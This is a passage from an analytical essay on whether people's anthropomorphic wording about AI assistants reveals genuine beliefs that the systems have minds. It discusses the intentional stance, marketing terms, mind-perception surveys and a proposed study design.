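*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what the thing is really like. But Dennett himself held that a thing has beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour in this way. A traveller who agreed with him could say that the assistant really does have beliefs and still regard it as software for buying tickets. So even a sincere "yes" to "Does it have beliefs?" can leave open what the traveller means.

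An analyst can best respond by looking at what the traveller says when the prediction goes wrong. Suppose the assistant keeps offering dawn flights after the traveller has asked it to stop. "It must still be reading my old profile" suggests that "thinks" was shorthand, because the traveller drops it as soon as a mechanical explanation is more useful. "It's sulking because I corrected it" suggests that the traveller attributes feelings to the assistant, unless the remark is a joke.

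The analyst can also look for conclusions that go beyond prediction. A traveller can predict which flight an assistant will suggest without feeling guilty towards it, so guilt is evidence of a belief (or at least a feeling) that the intentional stance doesn't explain. This check works better for feelings and responsibility than for goals and beliefs, because people use words like "wants" and "thinks" to make predictions.

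### Agents that people use as tools

Servants, interns and assistants are all people, and employers value them mostly for what they get done. So if a user calls an AI assistant "my intern", the phrase suggests both a person and a means of getting work done, and an analyst who has to label it either "tool" or "agent" will leave out one of those meanings.

The choice between "tool" and "agent" combines two questions, whether the thing can act by itself and whether people value it for its results or for its own sake. The table gives an example of each combination.

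| | Valued for its results | Valued for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| **Can't act by itself** | a pocket calculator | a grandfather's broken watch |
| **Can act by itself** | an intern | a friend |

Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* places a calculator near the bottom of a scale of human-likeness and an intern near the top. The scale is a sensible ranking of how human the metaphors' sources are, but a user who needs a column of figures added up may want the same thing from either, the correct total. Someone who switches from calling a program a "calculator" to calling it an "intern" may have noticed that it now does more without instructions, without feeling any fonder of it.

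A system can act and still be a tool. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, although people still set its objectives and limits. Such a system can act without direction and has goals in a minimal sense, but the term doesn't imply human-like intentions or moral responsibility. Many users who call an AI assistant an "intern" may mean roughly this.

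Someone who calls ChatGPT an intern may not be thinking of it as a person. McGlone favours a theory in which a metaphor puts its target into a category that the source exemplifies. In "That surgeon is a butcher", "butcher" stands for people who botch delicate work, and listeners don't need to think about meat. "ChatGPT is an intern" could likewise put the program in the category of eager help that needs checking, which includes both junior colleagues and spell-checkers.

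McGlone's experiments support this reading. People asked to paraphrase "Dr. Moreland's lecture was a three-course meal for the mind" rarely mentioned links between ideas and food, and wrote instead about how much the lecture offered or how good it was. An analyst who mapped every feature of an intern's job onto a chatbot, including the desk and the line manager, would probably attribute ideas to the speaker that they never had.

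The analyst's reply is to code the two questions separately and to look for details. "It's my intern, I check everything" is about reliability. "It's my intern, and I try to give it interesting work" is about the intern's interests, which only matter if it has any. If researchers can interview the speaker, they can ask what an intern does that the program doesn't. (A survey on servant-like relationships, covered in the next section, deals with this combination of agency and usefulness more directly.)

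### Words that come with the product

Companies sell AI programs as "assistants", "agents" and "copilots", and customers repeat these words. According to Making Science Public, early metaphors for AI chatbots came mainly from technology companies and their marketing, from enthusiasts, and from the AI systems. A user who says "I asked my assistant" may therefore just be repeating the marketing term, without comparing the program to a person.

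Product names add to the ambiguity. Microsoft sells an assistant called Copilot, so the word may be a brand name rather than a metaphor. In writing, capital letters usually let an analyst tell "Copilot drafted it" from "my copilot drafted it", but a recorded conversation has none. Even the lower-case version may only be a casual use of the brand, just as British people say "hoover" when they use another company's vacuum cleaner.

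Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, argue that companies have a motive to promote the word "agent". They cite Google, which introduced its Gemini 2.0 model for a "new agentic era", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has written about AI agents joining the workforce. Timaite and Castelle warn that if the public comes to see these programs as agents, their makers may more easily avoid blame for what the programs do. This argument about incentives doesn't show that companies chose the word for this reason, but it does mean that a count of people who say "agent" partly measures how well the marketing worked.

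Timaite and Castelle also argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to machines, differently in different situations, rather than a property that a program simply has. If so, it is reasonable for metaphor analysts to study who calls what an agent, but they still have to find out whether a speaker is attributing agency or just repeating the product's label.

Speakers can also choose a metaphor because it helps their case. Michiel Smit, quoted in Making Science Public, points out that if AI is like a human brain, it can learn from books as schoolchildren do, and copyright holders can't object. If AI is a mere tool like a paintbrush or a camera, copyright should protect what people make with it. Lawyers for a company that wanted both results would have a reason to call the same program a brain in one case and a tool in the next. An analyst studying their metaphors would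 then learn about the cases rather than about the lawyers' beliefs.

Users also pick up wording from the programs, which say "I". If an assistant writes "I'd be happy to look for a later flight", the traveller may tell a friend, "It was happy to look for a later one." This sounds as if the traveller believes the assistant has feelings, but the traveller may just be loosely repeating what was on the screen. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* distinguishes human-like features that designers build in, such as first-person speech, from the interpretation that users make. A user's words can therefore come from the design without showing how the user interprets the assistant.

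The best way to tell users' own metaphors from those they picked up from the company is to look for words the company didn't supply. If the company says "copilot" and the user says "backseat driver", the user has thought about it, and is complaining that the program offers advice nobody asked for and leaves the work to the user. Researchers could compare users' words with the company's website and the program's messages, and set aside any that appear in either. They would lose some sincere uses of "assistant", but the remaining words would more likely be the users' own.

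### When "it booked the flight" is simply true

Some assistants can now make purchases, so a traveller who says "it booked the flight" may be describing exactly what happened. An analyst who treats the phrase as a sign of anthropomorphism would be faulting an accurate description.

This is a problem for MIP, which requires the coder to compare a word's meaning in context with a more basic one. Booking a flight means reserving a seat on it, which the assistant did, so a coder can reasonably decide that the two meanings don't contrast and leave "booked" unmarked. Another coder may think that only someone who understands what a flight is can book one, and mark the word as metaphorical. The two coders followed the same steps but reached different results because they disagree about AI.

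Verbs of thinking are even harder to classify, because experts disagree too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a dispute over whether language models know anything. Yildirim and Paul credit them with "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that allow useful predictions. Goddu and colleagues reply that the models don't know anything in the human sense. A coder who agrees with Yildirim and Paul might treat "it knows the timetable" as literal, while one who agrees with Goddu and colleagues would call it a metaphor. The number of metaphors in a study would then partly reflect the coders' views of AI instead of the users' views, which researchers want to learn about.

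A user who believes that the assistant thinks means "it thinks" literally. If researchers identify metaphors by what speakers mean, they will find the fewest among the users most convinced that AI has a mind. Studies that collect only metaphors would tend to miss these users.

Analysts do best to set aside whether a sentence is metaphorical and record what it attributes to the assistant. "It booked the flight" presents the assistant as the doer, and both coders can agree on this without settling what software can do. Researchers who need a count of metaphors can write an assumption into the coding rules, for example that every verb of thinking is metaphorical when its subject is a program, and report it with the results. They could also ask the coders beforehand what they believe about AI and check whether the answers predict how they code.

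What a speaker adds to a literal report can show how they think of the assistant. Someone who says "It booked the wrong flight, and I should have checked" and someone who says "It booked the wrong flight, and it ought to be ashamed" both describe the assistant as making the booking. But the first speaker accepts some responsibility, while the second blames the assistant and, if serious, implies that it could feel shame.

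### Jokes, manners and grammar

Dorst, in *Personification in discourse*, distinguishes between the linguistic form of a personification, the conceptual structure behind it and its function in communication. This distinction is useful for jokes, where the form can suggest a belief the speaker doesn't have. Suppose the traveller says, "My genius travel agent has decided that Gatwick is in Scotland." A coder could mark "genius", "travel agent" and "decided" as personification, but the traveller is complaining that the program is stupid.

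Analysts can often recognise irony from the mismatch between the praise and the event, and they can code it separately. They shouldn't discard ironic remarks, because they show what the speaker expected. The traveller expected the assistant to get Gatwick's location right, though people expect that of a printed map too.

Playful language is harder to recognise when it has become a habit. Someone who has always called their cars "the old girl" may call a chatbot "the little fellow" without believing that either has a mind. The best check is whether the speaker also gives other machines nicknames. A nickname used only for the chatbot is somewhat better evidence that the speaker thinks it has a mind, though it may only show affection.

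Politeness can also lead people to describe an AI assistant as an agent. An editor who tells a colleague "ChatGPT thinks your opening is a bit long" may be attributing their own opinion to the program because saying "I think your opening is too long" would be riskier. An analyst can compare what the editor tells the colleague with the editor's private notes. If "ChatGPT thinks" appears only when the editor has bad news to deliver, the phrase is mostly evidence of tact.

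People also type "please" and "thank you" to the program itself. This may be habit, as it may have been for the student who hesitated to be mean to his companion program. A user's explanation for the politeness is better evidence. "I always say please, it's how I was brought up" points to habit, while "I say please because it must get tired of being ordered about" treats the program as something that can get tired.

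In some languages, a noun's grammatical gender determines whether speakers use the word for "he" or "she", even when the noun refers to a thing. German speakers call *die KI* ("AI") *sie* ("she") because the noun is feminine, and *der Taschenrechner* ("pocket calculator") *er* ("he") because it is masculine. Neither pronoun suggests a person, so pronoun scores designed for English would be misleading in German. French speakers likewise use *elle* ("she") for *une calculatrice* ("calculator").

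An analyst can look for pronouns that don't match the noun's gender. A German speaker might call *der Chatbot*, a masculine noun, "sie" ("she"), perhaps because the chatbot has a woman's name. Question words are also useful, since German speakers ask *wer* ("who") about people and *was* ("what") about things, whatever the noun's gender. But the "who" in "Who wrote this, you or ChatGPT?" is weaker evidence that the user sees ChatGPT as a person, because one of the two possible answers is a person.

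Some languages mark doers more explicitly than English does. In languages with ergative case marking, the subject of "the boy threw the rock" takes a different form from the subject of "the boy fell". Timaite and Castelle note that in some of these languages, such as Samoan, the grammar can give clues about whom speakers perceive as agents. But an analyst would first need to know how much choice speakers have. If the grammar requires the marking on every subject that acts on something else, speakers have to use it for ChatGPT just as they would for a storm that sinks a boat.

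### How much a phrase is worth

Even with these problems, some expressions are more informative than others. As with the programmers who said that Claude "wanted" something, it depends on how much more often people who see the assistant as an agent use the expression than people who see it as a tool. Another invented example shows how large this difference can be.

Suppose that an analyst knows nothing about a user and considers it equally likely that the user sees an agent or a tool. Suppose also that 90% of people who see an agent say "it wrote" and that 80% of people who see a tool say it too. Among 100 people of each kind, 90 and 80 would use the phrase. If this user says it, the probability that the user sees an agent is

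90 / (90 + 80) = 0.53

The analyst has moved from 50% to 53% and has learned almost nothing.

Now take a rarer expression, such as "I felt bad for keeping it up so late". Suppose that 20% of people who see an agent say something like this, and 4% of people who see a tool do, perhaps as a joke. The probability is then

20 / (20 + 4) = 0.83

The rarer expression is worth far more, because people who see an agent are five times as likely to use it. For "it wrote", they are only 1.125 times as likely. (All these percentages are invented, and none of the studies described so far measured the real ones.)

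The conclusion also depends on what share of users see the assistant as an agent. If only 10% do, the rarer expression raises the probability that the speaker does to about 36%, so the speaker more likely sees a tool. An analyst who doesn't know this share can say that a remark makes the belief more likely, but not that the speaker probably holds it.

Avoiding a common phrase can be more informative than using it. On the same figures, 10% of people who see the assistant as an agent and 20% of people who see it as a tool never say "it wrote". If a user consistently says "I generated it with ChatGPT" instead, the probability that they see an agent falls from 50% to 33%, a much bigger change than the rise to 53%. But some people avoid "it wrote" because of an employer's rule or a style guide, and their avoidance would show little about how they see the assistant.

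Ten uses of "it wrote" by one user are hardly stronger evidence than one, because a person who has the habit of saying "it wrote" will say it every time. An analyst who treats each use as separate evidence would mistakenly raise the probability to 76%.

The table applies this to some remarks that the traveller might make. The last column is a judgement about each remark, not a measurement.

| Remark | Why someone who sees a tool might say it | What it is evidence of |
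|---|---|---|
| "It booked the flight" | it did | almost nothing about beliefs |
| "My assistant sorted it out" | the company calls it an assistant | almost nothing |
| "It thinks I like early flights" | it's a handy prediction | weak evidence of belief in a mind |
| "It's an intern who's read every timetable and never been on a plane" | it's funny | good evidence of what the speaker expects from it, weak evidence of belief in a mind |
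| "I told it not to worry about the mix-up, because it had done its best" | habit, or a joke | fairly good evidence of belief in feelings and goals |
| "I won't complain to the airline, since the mistake was the assistant's and it should put it right" | the speaker may mean the company | fairly good evidence of belief in responsibility |

The remarks in the last two rows are more informative because the traveller draws a conclusion from the attribution. People who see the assistant only as a tool have little reason to reassure it, or to excuse the airline because of what the assistant did. New and detailed comparisons, like the one about the intern, are better evidence of which features a speaker has in mind than stock phrases are. This fits Keysar and colleagues' finding about new metaphors. But people also invent comparisons to entertain, so a striking one may not be sincere.

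Informative remarks are also rare. In the invented example, 80% of people who see the assistant as an agent never say anything like "I felt bad for keeping it up so late". When a user makes no such remark, the probability that they see it as an agent falls only from 50% to 45%. An analyst who relies on these remarks will draw safer conclusions about the few people who make them but learn very little about everyone else.

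## Checking the language against other measures of belief

To learn how often people who see an AI assistant as an agent say "it wrote" or "it decided", researchers need evidence of those people's beliefs besides the phrases themselves. They can ask people directly or watch what they do.

Suppose a ward manager uses an AI assistant to draft the nurses' rota and says, "It decided to give Amir the night shift." An analyst codes this as an agent construal. The code has construct validity if it measures the belief the analyst intends it to measure. To check this, psychologists usually look first at whether a measure correlates with other measures of the same belief. If the code is valid, managers who say "it decided" should be more likely to agree that the assistant makes decisions, or to blame it for a bad rota. The code should also correlate more strongly with these measures than with unrelated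 traits, such as how talkative the manager is.

Researchers can easily overlook the second requirement. People's metaphors for AI predict how much they trust it, but this doesn't show that the metaphors measure whether people see AI as an agent. The manager may trust the assistant as a tool, the way people trust a calculator.

Poor measurement can also hide a real link. The standard correction is

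observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the wording measure × reliability of the belief measure)

If the true correlation between wording and belief is 0.5 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.35. A single remark is a very unreliable sample of how a person talks, so a study that collects one sentence per person could find almost no correlation even if wording and belief are closely related.

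### Agency and experience

Many direct questions about minds are based on a 2007 survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. They had people compare characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God, on capacities such as feeling pain and making plans. The answers varied mainly along two dimensions, which the researchers called experience (feeling things) and agency (planning, self-control and acting morally). People credited God with a lot of agency and little experience, and the baby with the reverse.

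This "agency" is a mental capacity and has little to do with who is the subject of a sentence. It roughly covers two of the five meanings of "agent-like", acting without direction and having goals, and part of a third, bearing responsibility. Experience covers the fourth, feeling. Neither covers the fifth, merely causing events, which is all that many agent construals express.

According to *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (2023), people see mammals as low in agency and high in experience, and robots as the reverse, which is another reason not to rely on a single scale from tool to person. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) places AI systems at moderate agency and low experience. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, cite research that places language models above Alexa and below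 more autonomous systems in agency. People credit language models with hardly any experience, though perhaps slightly more for Replika.

Nguyen and Wischnewski coded news articles and found a similar pattern, with many sentences in which language models act and none in which they feel. This is mildly encouraging for the analysis of language, but the journalists and the survey participants were different people, so the match doesn't show that anyone's wording reflects their own beliefs.

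### What people answer when asked

*AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a growing public readiness to see current AI as conscious. It cites a 2024 study in which Colombatto and Fleming found that most Americans would attribute "some possibility" of conscious experience to language models. "Some possibility" is a weak criterion, so this majority includes both people who are sure that ChatGPT suffers and people who think it almost certainly feels nothing but wouldn't rule it out.

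In a survey published in September 2026, Liew and colleagues gave 758 people moral dilemmas and told them to imagine asking a language model for advice. People who saw the model as more autonomous and intentional also rated it as more capable of moral judgement. So did people who saw it as more intelligent or likeable, but neither of those traits was significantly linked to seeing it as autonomous and intentional. A user can apparently think that a chatbot gives sound moral advice without thinking that it acts on its own.

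Other parts of the survey are less informative. Liew and colleagues found that people who rated the model as more "animate" also rated it higher on agency. But they define animacy partly as acting from one's own volition and agency as acting autonomously and intentionally, so the two ratings were almost certain to be related. The participants also only imagined the conversations.

Questionnaires and metaphors appear to give different results for age. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites studies in which children and younger adults anthropomorphise more than older adults, but in the American metaphor survey, older participants gave more human-like metaphors. This is some evidence that the two don't measure the same thing, although much of the research on age concerns robots.

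The standard questionnaire for measuring a person's general tendency to anthropomorphise is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley published in 2010. It has 15 questions, such as how far a fish has free will or a computer has a mind of its own. The evidence that it predicts how people treat a particular chatbot is weak, perhaps because only five of the questions concern technology. The rest concern animals and nature, so a person can get a fairly high score mainly by attributing human qualities to animals. Researchers who want to validate an analysis of what people say about ChatGPT would do better to ask them about that system specifically.

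### "Servant by default?"

Amazon reported in 2021 that users in India said "I love you" to its voice assistant, Alexa, 19,000 times a day. In *Servant by default?*, Tschopp, Gieselmann and Sassenberg (2023) quote this figure and point out that these users are not necessarily in love. They asked regular users of voice assistants what kind of relationship they had with the device.

Their questions came from the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people relate to one another in four basic ways, which can occur together:

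- authority ranking, as between a commander and a soldier
- market pricing, where both sides expect a fair return on what they put in
- communal sharing, as in a close family
- equality matching, as between flatmates who take turns

Tschopp and colleagues adapted 17 statements from a questionnaire on human relationships, such as "You are like leader and follower". Participants rated each from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (very true). The researchers surveyed 367 people in June 2021 and 362 in November 2022, about nine in ten of them in the United Kingdom. In both samples, communal sharing and equality matching merged into one factor, which the researchers called peer bonding.

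In the first survey, participants also answered seven questions about to what extent the device had thoughts of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness, desires, values and emotions. The last column shows how strongly each type of relationship correlated with these answers.

| Relationship | Average, 2021 | Average, 2022 | Correlation with seeing a mind, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority ranking | 4.74 | 4.86 | −0.03 |
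| Market pricing | 4.29 | 4.35 | 0.16 |
| Peer bonding | 2.46 | 2.42 | 0.53 |

Most users saw themselves as giving orders to the device, but how strongly they did so was unrelated to whether they credited it with a mind. This is the best evidence so far that analysts should not infer from words like "servant" or "assistant" whether the speaker sees a mind in the device. Comparisons with a friend are more informative, since peer bonding accounts for about 28% of the variation in seeing a mind (r = 0.53).

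The questionnaire has a weakness here because it assumes a relationship. Users who see the device as just a tool could still score high on authority ranking, since "One directs the work, the other pretty much follows" is true of a driver and a car. They could also score high on market pricing, since an exercise bike gives back roughly what its owner puts in. Tschopp and colleagues suggest that users who feel a sense of exchange are granting the device some agency. This seems too strong, because the correlation between market pricing and seeing a mind in the device falls to −0.05 once they account for the other two relationships.

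In the second survey, they also tested whether the product's label matters. Half the participants read about a "voice assistant" and the other half about "conversational AI". The order of the three relationships was the same for both, so the word "assistant" didn't make people see the device as more of a subordinate in particular. (It raised all three ratings slightly.)

Both samples date from before ChatGPT was widely used. The researchers didn't record how participants talked about their devices, and they recommend that future studies use transcripts.

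### Treating a computer socially and denying it

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues ran experiments in which people applied social rules to computers. In one, participants rated how well a computer had taught them some facts. They gave higher ratings when that computer asked for the rating than when a second computer asked, much as people are kinder when giving a teacher feedback in person. Yet the participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

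In a 2000 review of this work, Nass and Youngme Moon called such behaviour mindless, meaning that cues such as language trigger social habits before people consider what they are dealing with. Yan and colleagues note that Nass and Moon distinguished this from anthropomorphism, by which they meant a deliberate belief that the machine has human characteristics. Later researchers often call both anthropomorphism, describing the first as mindless and the second as mindful.

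The finding seems to count against using language as evidence of belief. If people can be polite to a computer without believing it has feelings, they can also say it "thinks" without believing it does.

But the participants' denials are also verbal evidence, and people may be wrong about their own beliefs. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) examined the explanations that people expected from three robots. Between two thirds and three quarters of these explanations were anthropomorphic, even for the robot that looked least human. When an earlier study asked people directly, they credited robots with mental capacities only above a certain degree of human-likeness. The 2025 paper suggests that people may see a mind in even the least human-like robot without being aware of it, and hesitate when asked. On that view, spontaneous wording is better evidence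 of what people believe than a survey answer.

People may have a robot say "I turned left because I wanted to avoid the chair" simply because that is easy to word and the alternatives are long. This explanation is simpler than attributing the wording to a hidden belief. The hidden-belief explanation is also hard to refute, since a "yes" in the survey counts as support and a "no" can be taken to mean that the belief is hidden. To test it, researchers would need to check whether people's wording predicts something that their survey answers miss.

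Bhatti and Robert, in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, call on researchers to separate mindless from mindful anthropomorphism and measure each. By contrast, Curșeu and Radu (2026), in *Beyond the Machine*, include both in a single definition. The choice affects what coders count. A question like "What do you think?" could easily be mindless, and when Yan and colleagues left such requests out of their count, two of their largest effects shrank by about half. (Their users were simulated, so this shows how sensitive the coding is, not what real users believe.)

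Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, questions whether anyone can attribute a belief to a robot without taking a position on whether the belief is real. Datteri argues that attributing a mental state to a robot already involves believing something about it, and that people differ in what else they believe about it. But Datteri also distinguishes attributing a belief from saying that the robot has one, since people can attribute beliefs silently. An analyst who accepts this account still has to establish that the ward manager attributed a decision to the assistant and didn't merely use the word.

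*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) describes a rare attempt to test whether people mean words like "knew" literally when they apply them to a robot. Participants read about an agent called Jarvis that knowingly risked damaging the environment. Jarvis was a human, a group or a robot, depending on the version. Participants then rated four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew about the damage, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. If people meant "knew" only loosely for the robot, they should have preferred the quotation marks or "had information", but they didn't favor the weaker wording.

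This is evidence that people mean "know" literally. It isn't decisive, because participants could agree with all four statements, and people who use "know" loosely might not bother with quotation marks. The experiment provides no evidence about "feel" or "want".

### Wording and belief in the same people

Very few studies measure both how people describe a machine and what they believe about it. In an older experiment, people read a health interview conducted by a robot or a human and summarised it in their own words. They later answered questions about whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings. Their summaries were substantially anthropomorphic, but their answers were only minimally anthropomorphic. An analyst with only the summaries would have greatly overestimated how much these people believed robots have minds.

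However, the summaries were about one robot in one conversation, while the later questions were about robot interviewers in general. People can find a particular robot rude and still doubt that robots have attitudes. Participants who had read about the robot interviewer also tended to anthropomorphise more when answering the later questions, so the two measures were somewhat related.

The largest study to use both kinds of measure is *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,101 people talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers instructed one version to behave as if it had feelings, friends and a past, and to agree if a user invited it for a run. They instructed the other to avoid "I" and never to make such claims. Participants then wrote a short paragraph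 about the chatbot, which the researchers scored with AnthroScore (the pronoun test). Participants also answered four questions about how human-like the chatbot seemed, taken from the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of ratings for robots.

Both measures were higher for the human-like version, but by very different amounts. The average questionnaire rating was 4 out of 5, against 3.25 for the plain version. The test statistics in the paper show how well each measure separates the two groups. If we pick one person from each group at random, the one who met the human-like chatbot gives the higher rating about 71% of the time. For the written descriptions the figure is about 52%, where 50% would mean no difference at all. (With all 1,101 participants, a difference that small would not be statistically significant, yet the paper reports that it is. Some descriptions may have dropped out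 of the analysis, in which case the true figure is somewhat higher.)

So people whose experiences clearly differed described them in nearly the same sort of language, at least as AnthroScore measures it. Scores were high for both groups. In the typical description of the plain version, human pronouns were about three times as probable as "it", although this chatbot would say, if asked, that it was just a language model. The scores were probably high because participants wrote things like "the chatbot was patient and helpful", which people mostly say about other people.

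Even a large difference in wording would not have settled whether wording reveals belief. The human-like chatbot could have raised the two scores separately, the wording score by giving people a childhood to write about and the rating by sounding natural. To test the link, researchers would have to check whether, among people who talked to the same version, those who wrote about it in more human-like terms also rated it as more human-like. People who rate a chatbot "human-like" may also be describing its manner rather than what they think it is.

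In *It was Tragic* (2025), people watched a robotic arm switch off. Most used words like "dead" or "dying" when it shut down without a specially designed movement, and "resting" or "going to sleep" when it made one. They also rated how alive and intelligent the robot seemed. But every participant described the movement in anthropomorphic terms, so the wording can't show which of them saw a mind.

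The experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* provides data for a better test, because the same people described a chatbot and assigned responsibility for harm. Hou and colleagues compare only the groups who read different articles, but they have published the anonymous answers, so somebody could easily check whether people who use more anthropomorphic phrases also hold the AI more responsible. This check would cover only one of the five attributions, and a weak result would be hard to interpret because each person gave only two short descriptions.

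### A study that could separate tool from agent

A proper test would need more language from each person and more specific questions. Researchers could recruit people who regularly use the same assistant for similar work, such as ward managers who use it for rotas, and proceed roughly as follows:

1. Have each manager record short spoken accounts of the working day for two weeks, without mentioning that the study is about AI.
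2. Collect what the same managers say about ordinary software, such as the spreadsheet that holds the staff list.
3. Mark every mention of either program, whether it is the subject ("it moved Amir") or not ("I used it for the rota", "I had it redo Tuesday").
4. Replace the programs' names with a neutral label, and have coders who haven't seen the managers' other answers code the five attributions separately, with "not stated" as an option.
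5. Observe what the managers do when a draft rota contains a mistake.
6. Play back some of their own remarks about both programs, and ask what they meant.
7. Ask directly about each of the five attributions.

The questions come last because asking a manager whether the assistant has feelings may prompt them to talk about its feelings. We need the ordinary software for comparison because people personify that too. Curșeu and Radu cite a study in which people ascribed human-like features equally to chatbots and interactive websites.

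For the sixth step, Datteri's list of positions that people can take on a robot's mind would make a good set of possible answers. Suppose a manager has said, "It thinks Amir likes nights." The researchers could ask which of these comes closest to what the manager meant:

- It really does think so (realism).
- It doesn't think anything (eliminativism).
- Something in the program makes the remark true, but it isn't a thought (reductionism).
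- It thinks so only as a character in a story does (fictionalism).
- I have no idea whether it thinks (agnosticism).
- I put it that way because it helps me predict the rota (instrumentalism).

Datteri treats the last position differently from the others, because a person can adopt an assumption for a purpose without believing it. A manager could therefore choose it along with any of the others, so the researchers should allow more than one answer.

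The behaviour in the fifth step has to match the attribution. The table suggests some tests.

| Attribution | Remark | What to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Causes events | "It put Amir on nights" | whom the manager names in a report of what happened |
| Acts without direction | "It swapped them without asking me" | whether the manager limits what it can change |
| Has goals or beliefs | "It thinks Amir likes nights" | no clear test |
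| Feels | "It was hurt when I binned its draft" | whether the manager gives up a small payment to avoid insulting it |
| Bears responsibility | "The clash is its fault" | how the manager divides blame between the assistant, its maker and the staff |

There is no clear test of whether people believe an assistant has goals or beliefs, because a manager can take the intentional stance toward it without believing it has either. The researchers would therefore have to rely on the follow-up questions. The payment is a better test than politeness of whether people believe the assistant has feelings, because people can be polite without giving anything up.

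Researchers might also record whether managers publish a rota without checking it. But this is hard to interpret, because a manager who never checks may see the program as either a reliable tool or a competent agent. Ratings of blame, which the "Dr. A.I." experiment used, are more relevant, provided that managers can also blame the company. Otherwise, a manager who holds the people who built the program responsible has to blame the program itself.

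The researchers should then check whether each kind of remark predicts the matching belief better than it predicts the others. Suppose remarks about feeling correlate at 0.40 with answers about feeling and at 0.10 with answers about responsibility, and remarks about responsibility show the reverse. That would be good evidence that analysts can use language to tell the attributions apart. If every kind of remark correlated at 0.40 with every kind of answer, the remarks would more likely reflect something general, such as fondness for the assistant or a lively way of talking.

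Tschopp and colleagues cite a recommendation to include about 250 people when estimating a correlation, so that the estimate is stable. The proposed study would probably need more people to analyze remarks about feelings, because these are rare and many managers may never make one in two weeks. For common phrases such as "it wrote" or "it decided", 250 people would be plenty, and the researchers could replace the invented percentages with measured ones.
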